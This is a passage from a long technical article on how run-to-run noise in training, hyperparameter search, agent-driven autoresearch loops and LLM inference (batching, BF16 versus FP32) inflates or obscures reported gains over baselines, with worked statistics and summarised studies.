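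On average, the tuning outcomes varied about as much as results did when Bouthillier and colleagues kept the settings fixed and changed only the initial weights. The search spaces included the best settings from the original studies, so a lack of good values to choose from did not cause the variation.

Repeated runs of the final settings do not reveal the variation between searches. If a researcher tunes once and averages n runs of the chosen settings, the variance of her result is roughly τ² + σ²/n, where τ is the standard deviation between searches and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same settings. This assumes the two sources are independent, which is a simplification. If both τ and σ are 0.22 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.23, but her error bar is 0.07 because it reflects only the spread between those runs. More runs would shrink the error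 bar without making the result much more certain. Only repeating the search would reduce the remaining uncertainty, and at 200 trials per search few researchers have the compute to do so.

### When an agent edits the baseline

AI agents can now do the tuning. In a loop known as autoresearch, a language model edits a training script, runs it and, if the score improves, keeps the edited script as the baseline for the next attempt. The edits can go well beyond hyperparameters, but the loop still chooses edits by their noisy scores, and it can run hundreds of trials without anyone looking at them.

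If the loop compares one new run of each version and requires no minimum gain, it accepts a useless edit half the time. Zanolini and Le tested this on a small model with an edit that only renamed a variable, and the loop accepted it 8 of 20 times.

Many loops store the baseline's score instead of measuring it again. A useless edit then has to beat the highest score so far, so the loop accepts the tenth one with a probability of only 1 in 11. Over 100 useless edits, the loop accepts about four on average, and with σ = 0.22 the recorded score rises by about 0.55 points. The log looks like that of a successful search, although the code is no better than at the start.

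A lucky score can also make the agent reject real improvements. Suppose the stored score is 0.55 points too high and the agent finds an edit worth 0.3 points. A single run of the edited code would beat the stored score only about one time in eight, compared with about nine times in ten if the stored score were accurate.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, call the acceptance of lucky runs "champion pollution". Their system is a team of AI agents that all build on one shared best version, the champion, so one mistaken acceptance affects every later comparison. To prevent this, they use a rule based on σ:

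1. If a new version beats the champion by more than 2σ, the system accepts it.
2. If it beats the champion by 2σ or less, the system runs it again with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the champion.
3. Otherwise, the system rejects it.

The system estimates σ from the pairs of scores that these second runs produce. Both runs in a pair use the same code, so half the average squared difference between their scores estimates σ². The system uses a cautious default until it has three pairs, and it stops updating the estimate after five. An estimate from five pairs still has a standard error of about a third of σ.

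The rule is less strict than it sounds. The champion's score is usually noisy too, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the 2σ threshold is only 1.4 standard deviations of that difference. If the champion has had one ordinary run, a useless edit clears the threshold on the first seed about 8% of the time. Including edits that pass with the second seed, the system accepts about 34% of useless edits, compared with 50% without the rule. It would accept about 26% if the champion's score were exactly right.

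Gao and colleagues measured a σ of about 0.0007 bits per byte when training a small language model. Starting from an already improved script, their system accepted seven changes in 100 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730 (lower is better). This total gain is 6.7σ, whereas 100 useless edits would produce an apparent gain of about 2.5σ, so most of the improvement is probably real. But the average accepted change improved the score by only about one σ, so some of the seven may have done nothing.

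After 50 experiments from the same starting script, the system and the single-agent Autoresearch program reached best scores of 0.9777 and 0.9790. The difference of 0.0013 is smaller than 2σ, and each score comes from a single search, so this comparison would not pass the system's own rule without a second run.

*MLE Agents* (2026) uses a fixed margin instead. Its agents modify the ranking model of a large recommendation system, and a candidate has to beat a "variance probe" from the same round by at least 0.0005 in NE, its error measure. The more candidates are tried, the more likely it is that one will clear a fixed margin by luck. If each useless candidate has a 2% chance of clearing it, at least one of 20 independent useless candidates will do so about a third of the time. A later experiment on the live service, which was not used for selection, found 0.23% more searches, so the evidence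 for the final model's advantage does not come from the training scores alone.

Another approach is to let the agent search on noisy scores and check only the final result. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) used an agent to develop programs that steer spacecraft. They point out that the agent has to search on single noisy runs, whereas a claim about a method concerns its average over seeds. When the search stops, they measure the noise for that problem, run the best configuration with fresh seeds, and undo the agent's edits one at a time to see which of them matter. This last step can remove useless edits that the search accepted. In both of their problems, the best configuration was still ahead by many standard deviations.

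Selection makes the winner's first score too high on average, but the score does not always fall when the winner runs again. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) reran the best of 44 candidates with unchanged code and five fresh seeds. The winner's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, rose from 0.6019 to an average of 0.6164, with a spread of 0.0166. Its first run may have been ordinary or even unlucky. The paper still used the fresh average as its main result, which was the right choice because no one could have known in advance which way the score would move.

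### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Surprisingly, Hu and Tang found no improvement in the final result when a loop rejected more of the lucky candidates. In their experiments, a language model rewrites the instruction it uses to solve a task, and the noise comes from scoring each version on a small set of questions rather than from training networks.

In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the loop scores them on the same 16, 64 or 256 questions. Hu and Tang also score the results on 600 questions that the loop never uses. If a rewrite changes whether the answer is right for a tenth of the questions, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 8 points with 16 questions and 2 points with 256. Both standard deviations are far larger than the training noise of a typical image classifier.

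Most rewrites after the first did harm, and only 4% to 39% improved on the current version. This makes the selection bias worse. If a rewrite lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the noise, the loop still accepts it about 16% of the time, and when accepted, it appears to raise the score by half a standard deviation on average.

In the main study, which had a plan written in advance, loops that accepted every apparent improvement ended with scores 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The same problem appeared in GEPA, a published program for improving instructions. When GEPA started from its own best version and used 16 questions, its reported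 gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Hu and Tang compared this greedy acceptance with stricter rules, all using 16 questions. One rule chose the best candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Its final accuracy was 1.6 points below that of greedy acceptance (standard error 1.2). Another rule used results from a pilot study to estimate how much of each gain was real, and its final accuracy was 2.1 points below (standard error 1.1). On a question-sorting task, a standard significance test at the 5% level scored 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with one model and 12.3 points below with another.

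Strict rules can do worse because they also reject real improvements, few of which look convincing with only 16 questions. The greedy loop may also keep out many harmful changes, along with some good ones, because once it has accepted a lucky version, the next one has to beat an inflated score. Gains accepted over an already selected version were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the calculation for fresh questions. This fits the explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

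*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared eight acceptance methods over 30 runs each, with 2,000 questions. Keeping the best candidate improved the system by 7.04 points on average, the paper's own stricter method, REUSE, by 7.02, and a very strict correction for multiple tests by only 2.35. In the runs with seeds 3, 4 and 5, keeping the best candidate accepted 35 changes, six of them falsely, while REUSE accepted ten and none falsely. A better rule may therefore give a more trustworthy list of which changes worked, even when the final system is no better. Such a list matters more to a researcher who wants to publish the changes as findings than to one who only wants a good system.

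Researchers can also get an unbiased estimate of a loop's progress without a stricter selection rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average bias of the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was about as large as a typical gain, so detecting small improvements would take a few hundred unused questions.

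These results may not fully apply to agents that edit training code. A fixed set of 16 questions favours the same version every time the loop uses it, whereas retraining a network produces new noise, so a second run can expose a version that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang did not study code, but *Beneath the Diff* (2026) did, and found that the gains inside such loops carried over less and less to data that the loop had not used. It attributes this to agents reusing a few underlying ideas in edits that look different. This problem is separate from noise, and a second seed would not detect it.

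## How does the noise become a reported gain over the baseline?

Once a researcher has finalized her method, she has to compare it with the baseline. Running each once and reporting the difference takes the least compute.

### One run against one run

If a single run's score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Summers and Dinneen measured σ = 0.22 points on CIFAR-10 with a fixed seed, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.31 points. If the noise is normally distributed, a change that has no effect will appear at least 0.3 points better than the baseline about 17% of the time, and at least 0.3 points worse equally often. A real improvement of 0.3 points will fail to beat the baseline about 17% of the time.

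These errors favour neither method on average, but selecting which results to publish introduces a bias. Suppose 100 groups each test a useless change with single runs, and only those that see a gain of at least 0.3 points write a paper. About 17 papers appear, with an average gain of 0.47 points, even though every group reported its runs accurately. If the groups had averaged ten runs of each method, only about one in 900 would have seen a gain of at least 0.3 points.

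### Which side does each practice favour?

Leaving failures unpublished is one of several practices that give one side an advantage.

| Practice | Usually favours | Would averaging more runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the new method many attempts and the baseline one | New method | Yes, if every attempt counts |
| Tuning only the new method | New method | No |
| Copying the baseline's score from a paper that reported a lucky run | Baseline | Yes, if they include new runs of the baseline |
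| Rerunning the baseline once on other hardware or libraries | Either, but often the new method | Not if the set-up changes its average |
| Fixing a data-pipeline fault only in the new code | New method | No |
| Leaving disappointing comparisons unpublished | New method | Yes, because fewer useless methods would appear to win |

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation of the first practice. The researchers fine-tuned one image classifier with 500 different seeds. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew ten runs and treated the best three as results from a "new method" and three random runs as the baseline. The best three of ten draws from a normal distribution average about 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean.

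A common rule of thumb declares one method better if its average minus one standard deviation exceeds the other method's average plus one standard deviation. By this rule, the imaginary method won 34.5% of the trials. A paired t-test found a statistically significant difference in 14.1%, compared with about 5% expected without the selection. The rates reached 40.2% and 19.1% with differentially private training, which adds random noise to the gradients to protect the people in the data. Many of these false wins would be too small to publish, since σ was only 0.02 points in ordinary fine-tuning. With the strongest privacy setting, σ was 0.23 points, so the selection would add about 0.25 points.

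Unequal tuning biases a comparison even without noise. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, reports that researchers often tune their favoured method and neglect the baselines, and that weak baselines spread when later papers reuse an experimental design. Poor tuning can also make a baseline noisier. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) tests networks that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. Changing the seed moved the best models' scores by at most 0.1 points but had larger effects at poorer settings. An untuned baseline may therefore score lower on average, and its score from a single run may be less reliable.

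Copying a baseline's score from its paper can put the new method at a disadvantage. If the paper reported the best of five runs, the score is about 1.16σ too high, or 0.26 points when σ is 0.22. A later method that is 0.2 points better will lose on average if its developer reports an ordinary run. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms, avoids passing on such a score by rerunning the winners of its search and reporting the new results. These were lower than the original ones on seven of nine tasks.

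Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, found a much larger inflation in UB-GOLD, a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs such as odd molecules. Later papers reuse its baseline scores. For each of its 12 detectors, the code saves the network at several points in training and keeps the version with the highest test score. Compared with using the final version, this raised the average score by 5.12 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. About half of this gain came from choosing and scoring on the same graphs. A new detector scored on its final version would therefore be about 5 points below an equally good baseline. But eight of the 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined also used test labels to choose versions or settings, so in some comparisons the two biases may partly cancel. The two best detectors stayed on top under every selection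 rule, but the order of the others depended on the rule, the settings and the seed.

A copied score may also come with an error bar that is too small. In 2021, Dormann and colleagues reported that their method reached 70.1% accuracy at the weakest of three privacy settings, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. When the 2025 study of private training reran the method's official code, it got 68.88% with a standard deviation of 1.62 points. Anyone who copied the published figures would need a higher score to beat the baseline, but would also think a one-point gain was well outside the noise.

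Rerunning the baseline avoids these problems but can introduce a difference in set-up. This often favours the new method, because its developer has tuned it on the machine and libraries used for the comparison. The size of the effect varies widely. According to the same study, versions of one private-training method written in two software libraries, JAX and PyTorch, typically differ by 1 to 2 points. In the knowledge-tracing study, moving from CPU to GPU with the same version of TensorFlow changed results by only 0.1 points, slightly less than changing the version did. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a result that failed to reproduce because a library had changed, although the discrepancy looked like seed noise.

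Evaluation settings can lower a rerun baseline too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the researchers tested the language model Qwen3 before training it further, and it scored lower than its maker had reported. They note that this difference between protocols does not prove that either side made an error. But a gain over the rerun baseline will look larger than a gain over the published score. This may have misled other researchers. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a team that re-examined seven papers on improving language models' reasoning found that the starting models' scores were "significantly underreported" compared with earlier results.

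Data-pipeline faults can favour either the new method or the baseline. The new method has an advantage if only its code includes the DataLoader fix. It has a disadvantage if its score includes forecasts for a difficult last batch that the baseline's published score leaves out.

The best evidence on unpublished failures comes from *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), a review of articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs that researchers leave unfavourable results out of their articles or don't publish them at all. Their review doesn't show how much of this overoptimism comes from run-to-run noise, but noise gives researchers more favourable results to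 select from.

### When the new method is steadier

Some new methods replace a non-deterministic operation, for example a kernel that uses atomic additions. The baseline and the new method may then have different spreads, σ_B and σ_N. With k runs of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

√((σ_N² + σ_B²) / k).

If the seeds vary, the two methods' spreads will probably be similar, because removing GPU noise from an image classifier hardly reduces its total noise. The problem arises when the researcher fixes the seed. Suppose she then runs each method five times. The baseline averages 93.2% with a σ of 0.22 points, and the deterministic new method scores 93.4% every time. Setting σ_N to zero gives a standard error of 0.10 points, so the 0.2-point gain looks like two standard errors.

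But the new method's five identical runs provide no more information than one run, and a different seed would have produced a different score. If its σ across seeds is also 0.22, the standard error of the gain is 0.24, which is larger than the gain itself. The baseline's five runs provide more information because GPU noise changes the course of training much as a new seed does.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) shows how misleading such an error bar can be. The researchers tested a search driven by a language model on 120 tasks. The number of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four repetitions from the same initial samples. Across three different sets of initial samples, the standard deviation was 2.24, about twelve times as large.

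A steadier method can also have a higher average without doing better in a successful run. A baseline that reaches 76% in two runs out of three and 69% in the third averages 73.7%. A version that always reaches 76% is 2.3 points better on average only because it never fails. That may be worth publishing, as long as the paper presents it as an improvement in reliability. If both papers report only their best run, the steadier method loses its advantage. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalisation, and the results were noisier without it. If both networks had the same true average, the best of five runs would be about 0.65 points higher without batch normalisation.

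A small spread across seeds doesn't by itself show that an algorithm is good. In one *RLDISCOVER* task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the baseline failed with all ten seeds and so scored exactly −200 each time. The new algorithm reached the goal with eight of the ten seeds and averaged −144.9. In an earlier test with three seeds, it had failed twice and averaged −178.6. If it fails on a fifth of its runs, two failures in three runs would happen about one time in ten.

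*Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) repeated two procedures with the same nominal seed. Counts out of 60 differed between repeats by an average of 2.04 for the noisier procedure and 0.3 for the other. The difference between the procedures was 2.87, so two counts from separate reports could not reliably show which was better. The researchers instead compared both procedures within each execution and repeated the executions, which gave a difference 4.3 standard errors from zero.

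### Published gains and benchmark variance

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the noise in their benchmarks with the progress papers had reported on them. They took published scores by year from Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results, and marked which new records were probably significant improvements over the previous best. Some were not. The noise, measured by σ, was of the same order as a typical improvement.

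The published improvements averaged about 2σ, where σ includes both the spread of reruns on fixed data and the variation from drawing different training and test examples. With one run of each method, a difference has to exceed about 2.3σ to keep false detections at 5%, so the average improvement would not have been convincing from a single pair of runs. Drawing different examples was the largest source of variation in the experiments, while the initial weights usually contributed less than half as much variance. Published gains would look more secure against rerun noise alone, but that comparison would only test whether one method is better on that particular training and test data.

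*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others. Only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers (outlining organs or tumours, for example) tested whether the difference was statistically significant. Among the classification papers, the median lead in accuracy was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images, so the leading method typically classified about five more images correctly.

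The researchers then estimated the probability that each paper's top method was not really better than the runner-up. It was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% for 58% and 25% respectively. Since they did not have the papers' predictions, they estimated from other datasets how closely two models' results usually agree. Their conclusions held when they varied these estimates. The calculation accounts only for chance in which images are in the test set, and leaves out noise in training and any selection of favourable runs, so the true probabilities may be higher.

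### How often do common comparisons go wrong?

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated three rules for deciding whether one method is better than another, using the variances from their five tasks. They counted an improvement as meaningful if the new method beats the baseline in at least 75% of paired runs. The first two rules in the table require a lead of about 2σ, the average published gain. The third estimates the proportion of paired runs the new method wins and requires the confidence interval for that proportion to lie entirely above 50% and extend past 75%.

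| Rule | Accepts a method that is no better | Misses a meaningful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each, lead above 2σ | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 runs of each, lead above 2σ | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Share of 50 pairs that the new method wins | About 5% | About 30% |

A short calculation explains most of the first row. When two methods are equally good, a given one will lead by 2σ or more about 8% of the time by chance, because 2σ is 1.4 standard deviations of the difference. A method that wins exactly 75% of pairs of runs is better on average by only 0.95σ, so a single pair will show it leading by 2σ or more less than a quarter of the time.

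Averaging 50 runs makes a researcher miss more improvements because the average settles close to the true lead of 0.95σ, so it almost never reaches 2σ. The problem is the fixed threshold, which a t-test would lower as the number of runs grows.

### A bag-of-words baseline that drifted

Okoe-Mensah discovered the noise in his baseline before he published, and changed how he ran the whole study as a result. His data come from a 2006 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues for sorting medical articles, and his baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which considers only the words an article contains. He first ran it once per topic. In those runs, expert subject headings beat automatic ones by 0.125 on statins, but trailed them by 0.010 on opioids and 0.030 on ADHD.

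The scores changed when he repeated the same command, although the program set seeds for both NumPy and TensorFlow. On statins, the score for a single fifth of the data varied by as much as 0.144. He suspected the processor library oneDNN, but the two runs without it still differed, with advantages of 0.078 and 0.089, so it wasn't the only cause. He then mainly suspected the initial weights. The program apparently doesn't call Keras's own seeding function or TensorFlow's switch for deterministic operations. Adding those calls would have been an easy next test, but he chose to measure the variation instead of tracing its cause further.

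When he replaced the single runs with seven per topic, the advantage on statins fell to 0.096, and the two disadvantages became advantages of 0.007 and 0.006, neither distinguishable from zero. He does not conclude that expert headings make no difference on opioids and ADHD. By his calculation, a single run could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least 0.254 on opioids or 0.384 on ADHD.

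Another early run on statins had given 0.121. Both early results are higher than all seven later ones, which reached at most 0.114. Okoe-Mensah treats the early results as lucky draws from the same distribution. But chance alone would make the two early runs the top two of the nine only once in 36 times, so something in the software may also have changed between the sessions. Either way, if he had published the first figure, later researchers would have had a baseline result about 30% too high.

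He also ran BiomedBERT, a language model trained on medical abstracts, with five seeds. He had predicted in writing that expert headings would keep their advantage with this model. On statins the advantage averaged only 0.020, with a confidence interval that included zero, and he recorded the prediction as partly falsified. On opioids, four seeds gave disadvantages of 0.059 to 0.127 and the fifth gave an advantage of 0.082. He kept the fifth seed in the average because dropping it after seeing the result would have been another way of choosing runs.

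### Five conclusions that did not survive a new seed

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured its noise much later. The researchers were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, and the best of 15 versions scored 76.5% on their 1,000-question test, compared with 77.2% for the original model. They blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more datasets, none of which helped.

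They then retrained one version with three different seeds, changing nothing else, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. One run seems to have failed in a specific way. It left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and scored about 20 points lower on logic questions.

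The claims they gave up were about better data selection, better datasets and a changed training schedule. In a test of data selection, training on 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5%, and training on the same number chosen at random gave 69.0%. They calculated that confirming their largest single effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40, both more than they had the resources to run.

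One accuracy result held up because it compared groups of runs rather than a single pair. Six versions trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, while nine that had a second phase with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. The reasoning-only version scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings, and a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often a difference as large arises by chance, gave p = 0.0008. But the versions also used different datasets. When the researchers shuffled labels only within datasets, just 16 arrangements were possible and p rose to 0.125. The result also applies to only one model family. In another, which had one run of each kind, the order was reversed.

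With all three seeds, the retrained model reasoned in Greek, typically in 132 to 152 words. The researchers therefore also changed the paper's main subject from accuracy to the language and length of the model's reasoning. When reinforcement learning later raised accuracy by more than 3 points, they did not claim a gain, because the increase was within the 7.7-point range.

That range is only a rough guide, though, because it comes from three runs. They give an estimated σ of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If σ is 4.4 points and the scores are normally distributed, two runs of the same version would differ by 7.7 points or more about a fifth of the time, so a larger difference between two single runs could also be noise.

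### Has implementation noise alone reversed a published ranking?

No study appears to have shown directly that noise produced a published gain over a baseline. That would require rerunning a published comparison several times with the original seeds, data, hardware and libraries, and finding that the two methods change order. The known reversals each fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

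Some reported gains come from new seeds. Li and Talwalkar's random search beat DARTS with the first set of seeds and lost with the second. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a language model trains on the answers it gives most often. Of 175 problems, the model learned to solve 20 and lost the ability to solve 11 with seed 0. On the same problems, it gained 19 and lost 29 with seed 1, and gained 18 and lost 24 with seed 2. Anyone who stopped after seed 0 would have reported an improvement. The Greek study also varied the seed and did not repeat any training run with the seed fixed, so it does not measure implementation noise.

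Three other studies found that results varied between runs, but none showed that this had reversed a published ranking when seeds were fixed. Okoe-Mensah's results on opioids and ADHD changed sign between runs of the same command, probably because of a missing seed, and he had not published the earlier ranking. In *The Price of an Explanation*, eight runs with the same search seed and initial samples gave different scores on 23 of 120 tasks because the answers from a language model run by an outside company varied. The paper does not report that this reversed a ranking. Pham and colleagues came closest with image classifiers, because the results of their fixed-seed runs of ResNet-38 and ResNet-56 overlapped, but they were demonstrating the problem, not correcting a published result.

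The indirect evidence is much stronger. In the classifiers that Summers and Dinneen tested, GPU noise alone produced nearly as much variation as changing all the seeds, so it could reverse most of the close rankings that a new seed could. There may be no documented case only because researchers seldom run the necessary test. When they recheck a paper, they usually change the seed, the hardware and the libraries together, so they cannot tell which one changed the ranking.

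## How does the noise affect comparisons between language models?

A language model can serve as a baseline without any new training. Researchers download it or call it through a company's server, then score its answers on a benchmark. The weights are fixed, so there is no training noise, but the score can still vary between runs.

### Why the likeliest word can change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so many people assume that the same prompt will always get the same answer.

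The assumption fails when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different setup, the same model and prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore chose a different word, and the two answers diverged from there because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

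In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when other prompts run alongside the one being tested. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. We would expect this because a small change ε in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)ε, which is 0.25ε when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01ε when p = 0.99. The variation was similar in all four models and on every GPU tested. Fu and colleagues suggest that some models give less stable answers because they are less certain of their tokens or write longer texts, which contain more near-ties between tokens.

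### Two batch sizes, two sums

As Thinking Machines argued in 2025, these rounding differences on language-model servers come mainly from changes in how requests are batched, not from threads finishing in a varying order. A model's forward pass normally contains no atomic additions, so a server that processes an identical set of requests gives identical answers. In practice, the server groups requests from many users into batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Its kernels lack batch invariance, which means that the result for one request depends on what else is processed with it.

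Suppose one step of the calculation adds 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003, and the GPU rounds each total to BF16, a 16-bit format that most language models use. BF16 keeps eight binary digits, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Anything between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1.

- In a large batch, there is enough work for every processing unit, so one unit adds all four numbers. Each time it adds 0.003, the total rounds back to 1. The result is 1.
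- In a small batch, some units would be idle, so the kernel splits the sum between two of them. One adds 1 and 0.003 and gets 1. The other adds 0.003 and 0.003 and gets 0.006. Together they make 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

Real kernels usually keep more digits while adding, so the difference is smaller, but it can still change the outcome of a near-tie. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a study of deterministic inference, the shape of the matrices determines whether a matrix multiplication kernel splits a sum, and into how many parts. The steps that rescale values inside the model work similarly.

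Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, each of which could be as large as a million. The difference was the same every time the test was repeated, which rules out threads finishing in a varying order as the cause.

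They then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

Changing the batch size does not always change the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports running one prompt through a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in five ways: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128 prompts. Only the batch of 8 produced a different answer, which diverged at token 58. A researcher who tries two batch sizes and sees no difference may wrongly conclude that her baseline is repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that using language models as judges also assumes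 repeatability, so the grader's output can vary as well as that of the model being graded.

### Hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this changes benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They tested each set-up in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (which has 16 bits like BF16 but keeps three more binary digits) and the standard 32-bit format, FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

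| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The largest value, 9.2 points, amounts to fewer than three problems on AIME'24, but it is as much as chance could be expected to produce, since 30 independent coin tosses have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. For this model, greedy decoding removed none of the noise it was supposed to remove.

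Reasoning models vary more partly because they write more. Yuan and colleagues let them produce up to 32,768 tokens and the other two models only 2,048. Answer length also varied across the set-ups. For the same problem, the length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers who claim to shorten a model's reasoning therefore need to repeat their baseline as much as those who claim to improve accuracy.

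FP32 removes nearly all the variation because its rounding errors are too small to change the outcome of most near-ties. On MATH500, over 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP16 usually reduced the variation too, but one of the reasoning models varied more with it than with BF16 on AIME'24. That reversal may be due to chance, because with only 12 set-ups each standard deviation is uncertain by about a fifth.

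Yuan and colleagues also found that the token probabilities of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. A researcher whose machine is smaller than the one the baseline's developers used may have to change the number of GPUs, the batch size and the GPU model all at once.

### Many answers change but the average holds

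In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) looked at individual answers instead of averages. Rane had a 4-billion-parameter model answer 3,380 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming at temperature 0, using vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Rane then restarted the program, sent the same questions in a different order, or stored the model's intermediate results in an 8-bit format to save memory. The table shows how many answers changed.

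| Change | Texts that differ | Graded answers that differ | Graded answers that differ with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart only | 24.6% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Different order | 29.0% | 1.72% | 0% |
| 8-bit storage | 54.2% | 3.36% | 3.91% |

A new order changed whether about 58 answers were right or wrong, but overall accuracy moved by only 0.22 points because most of the changes cancelled out. If each change is equally likely to make an answer right or wrong, m changes alter the number of right answers by about √m. For 58 changes, that is about 7.6 answers out of 3,380, or 0.23 points, very close to the 0.22 Rane measured.

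The average is less stable on small benchmarks and with long answers. About 6% of graded answers changed on the MATH500 questions, which by the same rule gives a typical difference of 1.1 points between two runs. Fewer than 0.5% changed on the general-knowledge questions. Hu and Tang found a similar contrast when they scored one unchanged instruction in several runs on a busy server. Up to 9.8% of the answers to school mathematics problems changed, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%, while between 0.7% and 1.5% of answers changed on short classification tasks.

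In Rane's set-up, batch-invariant kernels removed every difference caused by restarting or reordering, so batch composition fully explains those differences. The kernels did not remove the changes caused by 8-bit storage, which come from the lower precision itself. In one comparison under the default kernels, 8-bit storage made 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. Someone who ran the baseline in one format and the new method in another could miss these changes if they compared only overall accuracy.

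These changes matter most when a paper counts individual problems. Suppose it reports that a new method solves 30 problems that the baseline failed. In Rane's test, just reordering the questions would make the unchanged model solve about 29 problems it had failed before, and fail about as many that it had solved.

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ruled out this kind of noise before comparing models. The same model answered 889 questions twice, and no question changed between right and wrong, so later changes had to come from the models themselves. Training noise was still present. When Schröder retrained four models on the same data with new seeds, between 90 and 144 of 2,340 answers changed, although average accuracy hardly moved. In the most uneven case, 87 answers changed in one direction and 57 in the other. That difference is significant under a standard sign test (p is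 about 0.02), even though only the seed had changed. A test on individual answers can show that two particular models differ, but not that one training method is better.

### An agent compared with itself

An A/A comparison runs a method against itself to show how large a difference noise alone produces. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) ran one almost by accident in *WatchPoint*, which presents a system of the same name that helps AI agents write web software. When an agent's code fails its tests, the system inspects the running application and reports what is wrong before the agent tries again. The researchers tested an agent with and without this help at temperature 0. Because the help comes only after a failure, the two versions should do equally well on their first attempts.

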